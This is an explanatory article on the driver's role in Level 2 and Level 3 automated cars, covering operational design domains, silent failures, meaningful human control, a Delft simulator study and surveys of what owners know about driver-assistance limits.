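# Driver training and system transparency in partly automated cars

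## What is the driver's job when the car is partly automated?

A partly automated car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself in some conditions, while a person sits in the driver's seat and stays available to drive. How much of the driving is left to that person depends on the system, the road and the weather, and can change several times in a single trip. Carmakers, licensing authorities and researchers have tried to explain this to drivers through methods such as supervised first drives, reminders of responsibility, and displays that show what the car has detected. Whether any of these methods work depends on what the driver is required to do.

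### Level 2 and Level 3

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive wherever a person could). The level applies to the feature that is running, so one car may offer Level 2 on the open motorway and Level 3 in a traffic jam. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and no outside test can conclusively determine it.

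At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does the rest. The system recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, so the driver has to watch for the others, respond to them, and correct the system when it makes a mistake. The driver must be ready to step in at any moment, with or without a warning, and also decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off.

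At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within stated conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the car issues a request. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who must be receptive to the request but need not monitor the driving, just as someone can notice a fire alarm without watching it. The car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing the request.

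SAE International's revised *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026) has new one-line, plain-language descriptions of the levels, separate from the formal definitions. It describes Level 2 as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary", and Level 3 as automated driving under defined conditions, with a person needing to drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.

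Level 3 has had a poor year commercially. Mercedes-Benz, whose Level 3 system Drive Pilot won approval in Germany at the end of 2021, left it out of the new S-Class and the revised EQS, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Mercedes replaced it with a more capable Level 2 system, which still requires the driver to hold the wheel and watch the road. BMW does not offer Level 3 on its facelifted 7 Series and cites weak demand, though it is still developing the technology, as Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Regulators are still preparing for Level 3, and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) covers the final text of China's first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4. But anyone who buys a new Mercedes S-Class or BMW 7 Series today will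 have the driver's job at Level 2.

### The operational design domain

Both levels work only in certain conditions. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving system: the type of road, the speed, the weather, the light, the state of the lane markings and so on. Drive Pilot makes a good example because its domain was so narrow. Put together from Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), a description of the American version by Fortune (2024) and the account in 凤凰网, the conditions were roughly these:

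- a motorway with fully controlled access, on a stretch that the maker had mapped in detail
- heavy traffic
- a speed of no more than 64 km/h
- daylight
- fair weather

All the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) have to hold at once. For example, a clear, dry, mapped motorway at noon was outside Drive Pilot's ODD if traffic was moving freely.

International rules leave many of the limits on when a system can be used to the manufacturer. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, summarises UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems. The regulation confines them to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate opposing traffic. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes while bringing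 the car to safety. It does not prohibit use at night, in rain or in roadworks. Each manufacturer states its own limits for those conditions, so they may differ between two Level 3 cars, and a driver who knows one car's limits may not know the other's.

The most important difference between the levels, for anyone designing a training session, concerns who enforces the domain. Level 3 systems have to monitor their own limits and refuse to run outside them. SAE does not define Level 2 that way. Some Level 2 cars do block activation in certain conditions, but the level does not guarantee it, and the decision to switch on remains the driver's. A Level 2 driver therefore needs to carry the list of conditions in memory and compare it with the view through the windscreen. (Some researchers would add moral and social conditions to the list, under the name "moral operational design domain".)

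### One motorway trip, in two cars

Suppose a car's automation works only on motorways, in fair weather, with visible lane markings and no roadworks. The driver joins a motorway on a dry afternoon, in slow and heavy traffic. Then it starts to rain, lightly at first and later hard enough to hide the lane markings. A few kilometres further on, roadworks shift the lanes to one side.

In a Level 2 car, the driver checks that the road, weather and lane markings are suitable before switching the system on. The car then steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches both the traffic and the system. If the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks in a bend, the driver brakes. When rain starts, the driver keeps watching and also judges whether conditions are still suitable. As the markings fade, the driver should switch the system off and steer. The car may display a message or switch itself off at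 this point, but it may also carry on for a time, following the markings badly or following something else, so the driver cannot count on a warning. The driver steers and controls the speed through the roadworks, then decides whether to switch the system back on once the lanes are straight and the road is dry.

In a Level 3 car, the driver does all the driving until the car offers automated driving. Mercedes-Benz says its Drive Pilot system checks its own health, the route and the surroundings before making the offer. After the driver accepts, the car adjusts its following distance and lane position before automated driving begins. The driver may then look away from the road and use the car's screen, subject to local law, but may not sleep or leave the seat.

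The light rain may not change anything. A Level 3 system can handle a short stretch of faint markings by using its digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and SAE leaves it to the system to determine when a temporary change means the car has left its operational design domain. If the markings stay hidden, the car issues a takeover request. The driver puts down anything they are holding, looks at the road, takes the wheel and resumes the full role of driver. If nobody responds, Drive Pilot brings the car to a controlled stop with the hazard lights on, places an emergency call and unlocks the doors. The driver cannot turn the system on in the roadworks, and it becomes available again only after the required conditions return.

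Even at Level 3, the car does not request a takeover every time the driver needs to take over. In the system that Bazilinskyy and colleagues simulated, the car kept to the main carriageway and did not follow the navigation, so the driver had to remember to take over before the exit.

### Requested takeovers and silent failures

In the Level 3 trip, the driver took back the wheel after a signal, which is called a requested takeover. In a silent failure, the system makes an error but gives no warning, because it has not detected that anything is wrong. If a camera breaks and a self-check picks up the fault, the car can show a message. But if the camera works and the software does not register a lorry across the road, the system's data show a clear road and the display does not change. The lorry itself is then the only cue, and the driver must be looking at the road to see it.

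This appears to be close to what happened on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla Model S crashed with Autopilot on and its driver died. In *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, Novakazi (2025) recounts the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings that the car gave no collision warning and did not slow down, and that the driver did not try to intervene.

Level 3 drivers also have some duty to respond without a takeover request. SAE International expects them to notice failures they can feel, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, but not that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. It is harder to say what the driver should notice if the system misjudges the road without detecting its error, since the driver may legitimately have been reading.

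*Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021) gives an early indication of how much difference a cue makes. In a simulator, 40 drivers used a Level 3 system for traffic jams, and in every drive the car came up behind a slow queue while the next lane was moving. One version of the system only slowed down to match the queue. The other also displayed a request to take over and change lanes, which the driver was free to ignore. Nearly as many drivers acted without the request (34 of 40) as with it (37 of 40), but those with the request reacted sooner. Mean reaction times ranged from about 4.7 seconds in one subgroup that received the request to about 10.8 seconds in another that did not. That gap overstates the effect of the request alone, because the subgroups had five members each and also differed in age, sex and practice.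 The experiment also did not test silent failure. Nobody was in danger, and in both versions the display changed, with a sound, when the car slowed, so every driver had more information than they would in a true silent failure.

In a later study on real roads, in November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors into traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The car issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. The assessors also took over 43 times without a request, often because they had seen trouble coming. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that safe use of Level 3 requires active monitoring, which makes the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 less clear. That may be right, but the participants were professional examiners who had been told to monitor the system and think aloud, so they could be expected to monitor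 actively whether or not Level 3 requires it. The study does show that drivers can decide to take over from their own reading of the road, as they ordinarily do at Level 2.

### Mental model, trust and reliance

Three terms describe how the driver relates to the system. A mental model is what the driver believes about what the system does, when it works and why it acts as it does. Trust is the belief that the system will do its part when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the driver leaves to the system in practice, and researchers infer it from glances, side tasks and the timing of interventions.

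One would expect the three to move together, and often they do. Novakazi reviews work in which incomplete mental models go with poorer awareness of the situation, and in which a mismatch between what drivers expect and what the car does leads to distrust. Several driving modes in one car add a further hazard, mode confusion, in which the driver is mistaken about which mode is active and so about whose job it is to watch. (What drivers in fact get wrong is a subject of its own.)

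But a driver can know the system's limits and still fail to watch for them. Suppose a Level 2 driver knows that heavy rain defeats the system. She has also driven this road in the rain thirty times without trouble, the car is holding its lane, and her phone has just lit up, so she looks down. Her mental model was correct, but it did not help because knowing a limit is different from checking every few seconds whether one has reached it. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* traces back to about 1950 the finding that people struggle to concentrate on dull work, even when they have been trained for it. It adds that supervision gets worse as the automation gets better.

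Drivers as a group can also report moderate trust in a system while some of them are unwilling to rely on it for a particular manoeuvre. In another version of the Muslim experiment, the car announced that it would change lanes in six seconds unless the driver cancelled. On average, drivers rated this version above the midpoint of the trust scale, though below the other versions. Yet 15 of the 40 pressed the cancel button or put their hands on the wheel. They said six seconds was too short to decide with faster traffic alongside.

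Drivers can rely on the system too much or too little. Overreliance is leaving more to the system than it can handle in the conditions, as when a Level 2 driver stops watching. The Safety Board attributed the 2016 crash to "inattention due to overreliance". Novakazi objects that a verdict of human error should be the start of an investigation, since it doesn't establish what the driver believed the car could do. Disuse is leaving the system off in conditions where it would work and would help. Training that frightens drivers may reduce overreliance but increase disuse, so a fall in use is not necessarily an improvement.

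### Four things a study can measure

A study of driver training can therefore succeed in several quite different senses. For the driver approaching the roadworks, the outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | The question on this trip | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the driver know that the system may not cope with roadworks? | A quiz on the system's limits |
| Intention | Does the driver plan to switch it off there? | A questionnaire about imagined situations |
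| Behaviour | Does the driver look up, and take over in time? | Eye tracking, time to takeover, collisions |
| Felt responsibility | Does the driver feel answerable for what happens there? | A rating scale |

A good quiz score is the easiest of these to produce, particularly if the quiz comes straight after the lesson. It shows that the driver can recall the system's limit when asked, but on the motorway the driver has to recall it without a prompt. Stated intentions have a similar weakness. People filling in a questionnaire imagine an alert driver who has already noticed the roadworks, but on the road the difficulty is largely in noticing them.

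Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. In SAE's scheme, a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user. SAE distinguishes these technical roles from legal ones, but a driver's duty likewise stays the same when the driver forgets it or feels that the car has taken it on. Conversely, a driver may feel wholly responsible and still glance at the phone, believing that two seconds will do no harm.

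A driver who watches the road does not necessarily understand why they need to. Many cars monitor the driver's attention and sound an alert when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. A driver who keeps looking up because of the alert may have no idea why rain matters, and may go back to their phone in a car without attention monitoring.

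## Why do researchers recommend training and reminders of accountability?

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, want drivers to understand what the car is doing and what their own role is, which an attention alarm cannot teach them. After a simulator study at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, they recommend familiarisation sessions, which show drivers how the system behaves, and reminders that drivers are accountable for what the car does. They base their reasoning mainly on a philosophical theory that is older than the study.

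### Tracking and tracing

The theory concerns meaningful human control, the requirement that an automated system respond to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour be traceable to a person able and aware enough to answer for it. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. If a weapon selects its own targets and kills civilians by mistake, perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Scholars and policymakers widely agreed that humans should keep meaningful control over such weapons, but had no detailed account of what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed such an account and began to apply it to cars.

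These researchers argue that a person can be present, and even able to change the outcome, without having the kind of control that matters for responsibility. For example, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information to decide anything. Someone who can steer a machine but badly misjudges its abilities does not know when to steer. This is true of a Level 2 driver who wrongly believes that the car has detected the lorry ahead, even if both hands are on the wheel.

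Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that for a person to be responsible for an everyday action, the process leading to it must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A phobia can block the response to reasons. For example, an agoraphobic may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside. A brainwashed person still responds to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a combination of people and machines instead of a single mind, and call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

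Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Testing for it means asking how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. For example, image-recognition software seemed to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies accurately, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car could likewise go for months without hitting a motorcyclist simply because one had never been in its path.

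The "system" here includes the people who operate it, which matters a great deal at Level 2. If the car's software fails to detect a motorcyclist, the car alone does not respond to the strongest reason to change course, but the system as a whole still does if an attentive driver steers away. If the driver has stopped watching, no part of the system is tracking the motorcyclist.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the traffic rules set by public authorities should count, and possibly not a driver's own reading of them. They also point out that designers can meet the condition by changing the road. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road closed to cyclists.

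Tracing concerns the people responsible for the behaviour. The standard example is a drunk driver who is too impaired to respond to reasons when they crash. We still hold the driver responsible, because responsibility traces back to their earlier decision to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person. For an automated system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses it can understand both its capabilities and possible effects and the fact that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

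The same person has to be in a position to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take care of them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap. The equivalent for cars would be an engineer who knows that the software misses some motorcycles but considers supervision the driver's job, and a driver who accepts that job but thinks the car detects every motorcycle.

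A familiarisation session can teach drivers what the system can do, and a reminder of accountability can teach them who answers for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for new training and licensing for users of automated cars, covering how the systems work and the risks and responsibilities of operating them. Their theory gives a reason to train drivers but doesn't predict that the training will work. They say psychological research is needed to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice.

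Researchers recommend training and reminders for the driver because the carmaker leaves part of the driving to the driver at Level 2, and no engineer can take the wheel when the car heads for a motorcyclist. The theory requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, though, and that person could be an engineer. The carmaker also chose this division of labour. A car that detected motorcyclists reliably and required less of its driver would meet the theory's requirement equally well, so training is one remedy among several.

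### Four properties

Critics complained that meaningful human control was ill-defined and gave engineers little to work with. In response, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, broke it down into four properties that designers could aim for:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain (moral ODD) and stays within it.
2. The people and the software have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
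3. The people have enough ability and authority to control the system that they can act on their responsibility.
4. The system's actions have explicit links to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The thirteen researchers, from fields including engineering, philosophy and design, drew up this list by brainstorming and grouping ideas, not by running experiments. They consider each property necessary for meaningful human control, but do not think the four together guarantee it. Each property can also be present to a greater or lesser degree. One of their two running examples is a car they call "conditionally automated", but its driver has to supervise it constantly, which makes it Level 2 in SAE's terms.

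For the driver and the car to have compatible representations, the driver needs a good mental model of the car. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a dangerous case in which the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Training is one way to prevent this, and they also mention designs that make the car's behaviour easier to observe and predict.

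The property about ability and authority puts a limit on what training can achieve. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver may have full authority to steer and brake at any time. If the car gives its warning at the very last second, or if months of passive supervision have dulled the driver's skills, the driver lacks the ability to use that authority. Practice may restore the skills, but it cannot add time to a late warning. Reminding the driver of their responsibility in such a car would increase the mismatch that the rule is meant to prevent. (Whether a driver who feels responsible also deserves the blame is a further question.)

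Two links connect actions to the people responsible for them. The forward link is a person's awareness, when they decide to switch the system on, that they are answerable for what follows. The backward link lets investigators trace a crash to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine a car that recognises an accident and pulls off the road, and which should then remind the driver of their duty to help any victims. This reminder supports the forward link. Driver training cannot replace a log of design decisions, which supports the backward link.

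### The moral operational design domain

The moral ODD includes the technical conditions of the ordinary ODD and adds the conditions in which people ought to use the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain the difference with a hammer, which people can use as a weapon but ought to use on nails. People know from common sense how they ought to use a hammer, and everybody agrees that the user is responsible for using it properly.

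Suppose a Level 2 system works on dry motorways with clear lane markings, and a nurse coming off a night shift wants to use it for the drive home. The drive meets every technical condition, but the system relies on someone to watch the road, and the nurse can barely stay awake. The trip is inside the ordinary operational design domain (ODD) but outside the moral ODD, because nobody in the car is fit to supervise the system.

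Other cases are harder to settle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list moral reasons that might go into the domain, including avoiding accidents, reducing travel time and giving older people more independence. These reasons can conflict. For example, an older driver who tires on long journeys might use the same system to keep visiting family, and reasonable people could disagree about how much fatigue makes this unacceptable.

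Software can enforce some of the limits, for example by refusing to run outside a mapped area. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think the moral limits are the hardest for software to enforce, because people disagree about them and nobody can fully quantify them. They conclude that the boundaries will remain blurred and that humans must understand them well enough to make decisions, including when to keep the system off. This is probably the best argument in the theory for educating drivers, because they have to know whatever part of the domain engineers cannot program into the car.

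### The Delft simulator study

George and colleagues studied whether drivers experience meaningful human control and whether that experience matches their behaviour. They recruited 24 students and researchers from Delft, aged 23 to 36, who had held a driving licence for at least a year. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands.

The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane rural road, and the drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer. Other traffic moved at 40 km/h in both directions. The car repeatedly had to pass slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane and back. Each trial covered about 1.4 km and took about 103 seconds.

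Every driver first completed four familiarisation trials: manual driving on an empty road, manual driving in traffic, and one drive in traffic with each of two kinds of automation. Nine main trials followed, one manual and eight automated, with four for each kind of automation in random order.

The two kinds of automation differed in how driver and car divided the steering. In haptic shared control, both applied force to the wheel at the same time, and the driver felt the wheel push toward the car's intended path. In traded control, only one of them had full control at a time. If the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, the automation stopped steering, and it gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

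In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them. The failure was silent, and the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers varied the motorcyclist's position to make the failure harder to anticipate.

They told the drivers to avoid collisions, stay on the road and keep to their lane unless overtaking. They also explained that the automation was still in development and might falsely detect objects, which could lead to a collision, and added, "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely." According to their discussion of the results, they also told the drivers that they remained fully responsible for the car's actions and had to stay aware at all times. Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which reports the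 same experiment, also lists responsibility for safety among the instructions.

After each automated trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Two concerned safety and trust, and the other five came from the four properties:

| Property | What the drivers rated |
|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Nothing |
| Compatible representations | Whether the car understood them, whether they understood the car, and whether the two worked together |
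| Ability and authority | Whether they had sufficient control |
| Links to a responsible person | Whether they felt responsible for the driving task |

George and colleagues left the moral ODD out of their comparison because it was the same for both kinds of automation.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Drivers reacted to the failures sooner in shared control than in traded control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also took over more often, applied a lower maximum force and kept a longer minimum time to collision. These comparisons call for some caution because George and colleagues detected reactions and counted takeovers differently in the two modes. In an exploratory analysis, drivers rated shared control higher on sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust.

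The researchers had also made fifteen predictions about how behaviour would relate to the ratings, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (coefficient −0.34, p = 0.001). But the car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the person driving. George and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning of the steering can create a feeling of being understood without any real adaptation. A driver's sense of mutual understanding is therefore weak evidence that the driver has an accurate mental model.

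In another result, contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to a failure tended to report more control over the car (a coefficient of 0.24, p = 0.014). Shared control produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings for control, which does not fit the possible explanation that feeling in control makes drivers complacent and therefore slow. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction calls for a larger correction, which may feel more like control than a small one, but they did not test this. The link between slower reactions and reported control is also fragile. It is not statistically significant in Suryana's analysis, which corrects for the number of predictions tested, although the link between steering conflict and feeling understood is.

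Even a fragile result like this is a reason not to use the ratings as a measure of safety. George and colleagues make this point themselves, noting that drivers may feel in control when their ability to influence the outcome is limited.

### What made drivers feel responsible

George and colleagues describe the responsibility ratings as relatively high in both modes. The difference between the modes was small and not statistically significant (−0.28 for traded control relative to shared control, p = 0.21, in Suryana's analysis). George and colleagues had expected drivers to feel more responsible when they took over more often or departed further from the car's planned path, but found no evidence for either. If most drivers gave high ratings throughout, the ratings may have varied too little to show a link with behaviour.

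The written answers after the final trial are more informative. Some drivers connected responsibility with knowing their role, which one described as supervising in traded control and driving in shared control. Another knew they were responsible even when not actively steering. Dangerous moments, such as overtaking, and distrust of the car both increased the feeling of responsibility. One driver attributed their distrust to using such a system for the first time.

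Other circumstances weakened drivers' sense of responsibility. One driver felt less responsible on a monotonous straight road and another in light traffic. In traded control, a driver who could let the wheel turn by itself felt disengaged. In shared control, a driver felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a movement. Responsibility was also ambiguous when the driver could intervene but could see that the car would complete the manoeuvre anyway.

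Most of these points come from one or two people, so they show what can affect a driver's sense of responsibility but not how often. Sorting the answers also took some judgement. The two researchers who did it initially agreed on 38 of 57 factors and settled the rest by discussion.

The comments about distrust and novelty point to a problem with the recommendation. Familiarisation makes a system less novel and, if the system performs well, may also make drivers trust it more. A familiarisation session could then improve drivers' understanding of the car but weaken their sense of responsibility for it. George and colleagues accept that attitudes to responsibility may change as people gain experience with capable systems.

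### Does the study support the recommendation?

George and colleagues recommend training and reminders in their discussion of the moral ODD. They write that drivers need transparency and familiarisation to interpret what the car does, and that training sessions like theirs can show routine and dangerous situations without real danger. They call reminders of accountability "essential" for aligning drivers' understanding of their role with the moral ODD. Elsewhere they conclude that telling drivers about their responsibility beforehand was enough for them to internalise it.

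The experiment cannot establish whether the familiarisation trials and instructions raised drivers' ratings, because every driver received both. The manual trial does not provide an unprepared comparison group, since the same drivers completed it after the same preparation.

High ratings have other possible explanations. Licensed drivers may already believe that they are responsible for any car they drive. People who have just been told that they are responsible may give the answer they think is expected. The car also headed for a motorcyclist in every automated trial, which would teach most people to stay involved regardless of the instructions. The drivers' comments about dangerous situations make this last explanation quite plausible.

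The researchers also did not measure the outcome that the recommendation is about. The drivers did not have to say where the system was suitable or decide whether to switch it on. A driver could have given the highest rating for responsibility and still thought it acceptable to use the system after a sleepless night. The evidence that familiarisation helped understanding is also weak. It consists of comments from two drivers, who wrote that getting used to the two modes during the experiment helped them understand the car's intentions.

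The instructions also combined a warning about the system's limits with a statement of the driver's duty, so even a comparison with an uninstructed group would not have shown which part of the message caused any difference. Other researchers have compared such messages in controlled experiments.

George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for an evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers. Their participants were young, mostly from one university, and could not brake. They drove the main trials for about 14 minutes in total, which is too short to show whether a reminder still has any effect after a month of uneventful commuting.

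A proposition by Suryana, who shares first authorship of the study, makes the long-term question more pressing. It accompanies the dissertation and holds that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Such propositions are meant for debate, and "only" is a strong word. But if this one is even roughly right, the effect of a reminder given at the start will fade as the driver sees the car perform reliably, and a simulator session with a failure every couple of minutes will overstate how long that effect lasts.

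The recommendation is best understood as a reasoned proposal that the Delft experiment did not test. To test it directly, researchers would assign drivers to familiarisation, a reminder, both or neither. They would then ask the drivers where the system is suitable and observe them over weeks of mostly uneventful driving, with failures so rare that the drivers had stopped expecting them.

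## What do drivers believe about these systems, and what does daily use teach them?

Owners mostly learn about their cars' systems from manuals, dealers, videos and websites, or by trying them out on the road. Surveys since 2020 suggest that this leaves large gaps in their knowledge, especially about the systems' limits. Studies that follow drivers for several weeks suggest that ordinary use fills some of these gaps but creates new ones.

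### What owners know

Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez of the University of Toronto surveyed 364 drivers in the United States and Canada between April 2020 and January 2021. Of these, 102 had a car with adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance or both, and 262 had never used either. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane-keeping assistance steers to keep the car between the lane markings. Together, they make up a basic Level 2 system. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) gives the full results.

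The drivers judged 51 statements about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane-keeping assistance, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Owners answered for their own car, and DeGuzman marked their answers against the car's manual and common limits that the manual left out.

Owners got 51% of the statements about adaptive cruise control right on average. Most knew what the system was for and that it might work poorly with dirty sensors. Fewer knew about limits that depend on the traffic and the road. Only 40% knew that the system might have difficulty with a stationary vehicle ahead, and 44% knew that it might have difficulty on a curve. Nearly half the owners gave the wrong answer on each of these points rather than choosing "I don't know". Just 24% knew that the system cannot use the car's full braking power, a limit that the manuals of eight of the 21 makes in the sample did not mention.

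Owners may know more than they used to. DeGuzman cites a 2008 survey by Jenness and colleagues in which 22% of owners expected their adaptive cruise control to work poorly or not at all with a stationary vehicle ahead, though the question was worded differently.

Owners and non-owners showed no measurable difference in their knowledge of the system's limits, averaging 47% and 46% on the limits common to all the cars. Owners did better only on the system's purpose and controls (59% against 49%). Drivers can evidently learn to operate the system without learning where it stops working.

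Drivers overestimated the system more often than they underestimated it. They gave wrong answers to 39–45% of the statements that tested for overestimation, but to fewer than 25% of those that tested for underestimation. For example, 37% of owners thought that lane-keeping assistance would make an evasive manoeuvre. Drivers were also fairly confident in their wrong answers, with average confidence ratings between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7.

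DeGuzman used signal detection theory to separate knowledge from a general tendency to answer "yes, the car can do that". Knowledge was measured as sensitivity, the ability to tell real capabilities from imaginary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For adaptive cruise control, owners scored 0.62 and non-owners 0.59, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.12). But owners leaned towards "yes" whatever the statement, while non-owners leaned towards "no". The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether experience made owners view the system more favourably or people who already liked the technology were more likely to buy it.

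About half the owners had read the manual, and 31% had learned by trial and error. Trial and error was the only method associated with significantly better knowledge. Owners who had used it had about three times the odds of getting more than half the statements right (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.0). The interval is wide, and because most owners had used several methods, DeGuzman could not isolate the effect of any one. Trial and error would also be risky to recommend, since a driver would have to approach a stationary vehicle to discover that the car does not brake for it.

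Among non-owners, those who knew more about the systems trusted them less, and those who trusted them less said they would be less likely to eat, text or do other side tasks while using them. These answers about side tasks are only stated intentions. Among owners, DeGuzman found no significant link between knowledge and trust, although the sample for adaptive cruise control was large enough to detect a link as strong as the one among non-owners. Perhaps people who have driven with a system judge it more by how it has behaved for them than by a list of its limits.

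### Whose job is it?

A driver also has to know which level of automation is running and what it requires of them. *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving* (Metz, Wörle and Neukum, 2024) reports a 2022 survey in which 211 members of a German test-driver panel read a description of Level 3 and then answered questions about it. Nearly all knew that the car would ask them to take over if the system failed, and that they could not drink more alcohol just because the car was driving. But many wrongly believed that the system would switch itself on as soon as conditions allowed, and more than 90% expected early warnings, which a car cannot give in a silent failure.

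The participants also read about four systems and decided whether each was Level 3. Only 42% answered correctly for a Level 2 motorway system. Most therefore classed a system that needs constant supervision as one that lets the driver look away, although they had read the definition of Level 3 minutes earlier.

Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, found similar confusion among 37 employees of Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, none of whom worked in automotive engineering. In March 2023 they read the institute's plain-language guide to the driver's role at each level of automation, then watched videos of the displays for seven systems. Those who saw marketing-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders of their role, identified it correctly only half the time. A group that saw descriptive names and reminders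 did better. The sample is small, but employees of a road research institute who have just read a guide ought to do better than the average car buyer.

Regular users are confused too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, surveyed about 600 owners of Cadillac, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla cars who routinely use partial automation. It reported the results in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*.

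People who buy used cars probably start with less information. According to IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022), they were substantially less likely than new-car buyers to know which assistance features their cars had, and less able to describe how those features work. In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) recommend that dealers explain each car's systems to its buyer, whether the car is new or used. They say researchers still have to work out how and when best to do this.

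### How trust grows and limits fade

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems followed the same drivers over several weeks, first in a simulator study published in 2013 and then, with colleagues, on the road. Both studies used only adaptive cruise control, so the drivers still had to steer. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes both.

In a simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same system. Before they started, 17 read an accurate description of the system, 17 read one that left out the problems they would encounter, and 17 read one that included additional problems that never occurred.

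Over the three drives, the drivers' beliefs converged on those of the accurately informed group. Trust rose steadily among drivers who had read the accurate description, even though they experienced the system's failures. It also rose, from a lower start, among those who had read too many warnings. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, trust fell steadily and did not recover. So a failure can correct trust, at least when it surprises the driver and happens early.

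The drivers also did a visual side task throughout, and Beggiato and Krems treated slowing down on it as a sign that a driver expected trouble. Accurately informed drivers slowed down on the task as a difficult situation approached, while drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had experienced the problem once. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred were already less cautious on the second drive.

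In the road study *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers new to ACC read the owner's manual and drive the same route ten times in two months. Trust, acceptance and learning followed the power law of learning, under which each drive adds less than the one before. In a common form of the law, the gap between a driver's current level and final level after *n* drives is proportional to *n*^(−*c*), where *c* sets the speed of learning. If *c* were 1, the gap after five drives would be a fifth of the gap after the first. The drivers' trust, acceptance and learning all levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours at the wheel.

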